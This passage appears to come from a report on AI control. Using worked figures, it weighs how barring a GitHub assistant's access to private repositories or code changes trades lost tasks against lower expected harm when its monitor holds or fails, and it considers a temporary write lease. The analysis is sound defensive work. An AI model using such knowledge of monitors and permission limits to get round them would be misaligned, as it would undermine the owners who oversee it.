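An agent with no permissions would score perfectly on every measure of harm, so tests also need to measure how much useful work each condition allows. RATION's benchmarks, described earlier, recorded completed tasks both with and without attacks. Zhou and Zhang would also measure how often the system interrupts the user, how much delay the checks cause and how many extra tokens they use.

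Suppose the GitHub assistant completes 88 of 100 ordinary tasks with the monitor alone. Barring access to private repositories reduces this to 87, because the tasks seldom involve them. Barring code changes as well reduces it to 79, because the assistant can no longer repair builds. Testers should use a realistic mix of tasks, because if they tested the assistant only on summarising issues, barring code changes would not appear to reduce the number of tasks completed.

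To weigh these losses against the harm, the owner has to measure both in the same units. Suppose a completed task is worth 0.01 units. Barring access to private repositories then loses 0.01 units per 100 tasks and lowers the expected harm of an attack from 5 to 4, so the limit is worth having if the chance of an attack during those tasks is above 1%. If the monitor has failed, the limit lowers the harm from 100 to 40 and is worth having if that chance is above about 1 in 6,000.

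Barring code changes is a closer decision. It gives up another 0.08 units and lowers the monitored figure from 4 to 2, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is at least 4%. If the monitor fails, it lowers the figure from 40 to 10, and the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The owner's decision will depend on how likely an attack is and how reliable the monitor has been, both of which are hard to estimate for an untrusted model.

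The owner could also test a lease that gives the assistant write access to A only while it repairs a build. This might recover most of the eight lost tasks. Flaws in code would again be possible during repairs, so the worst case in those sessions would return to 4 with the monitor and 40 without it. Testers should report those sessions separately, because averaging them with the many sessions without write access would make the lease look safer than it is during repairs.
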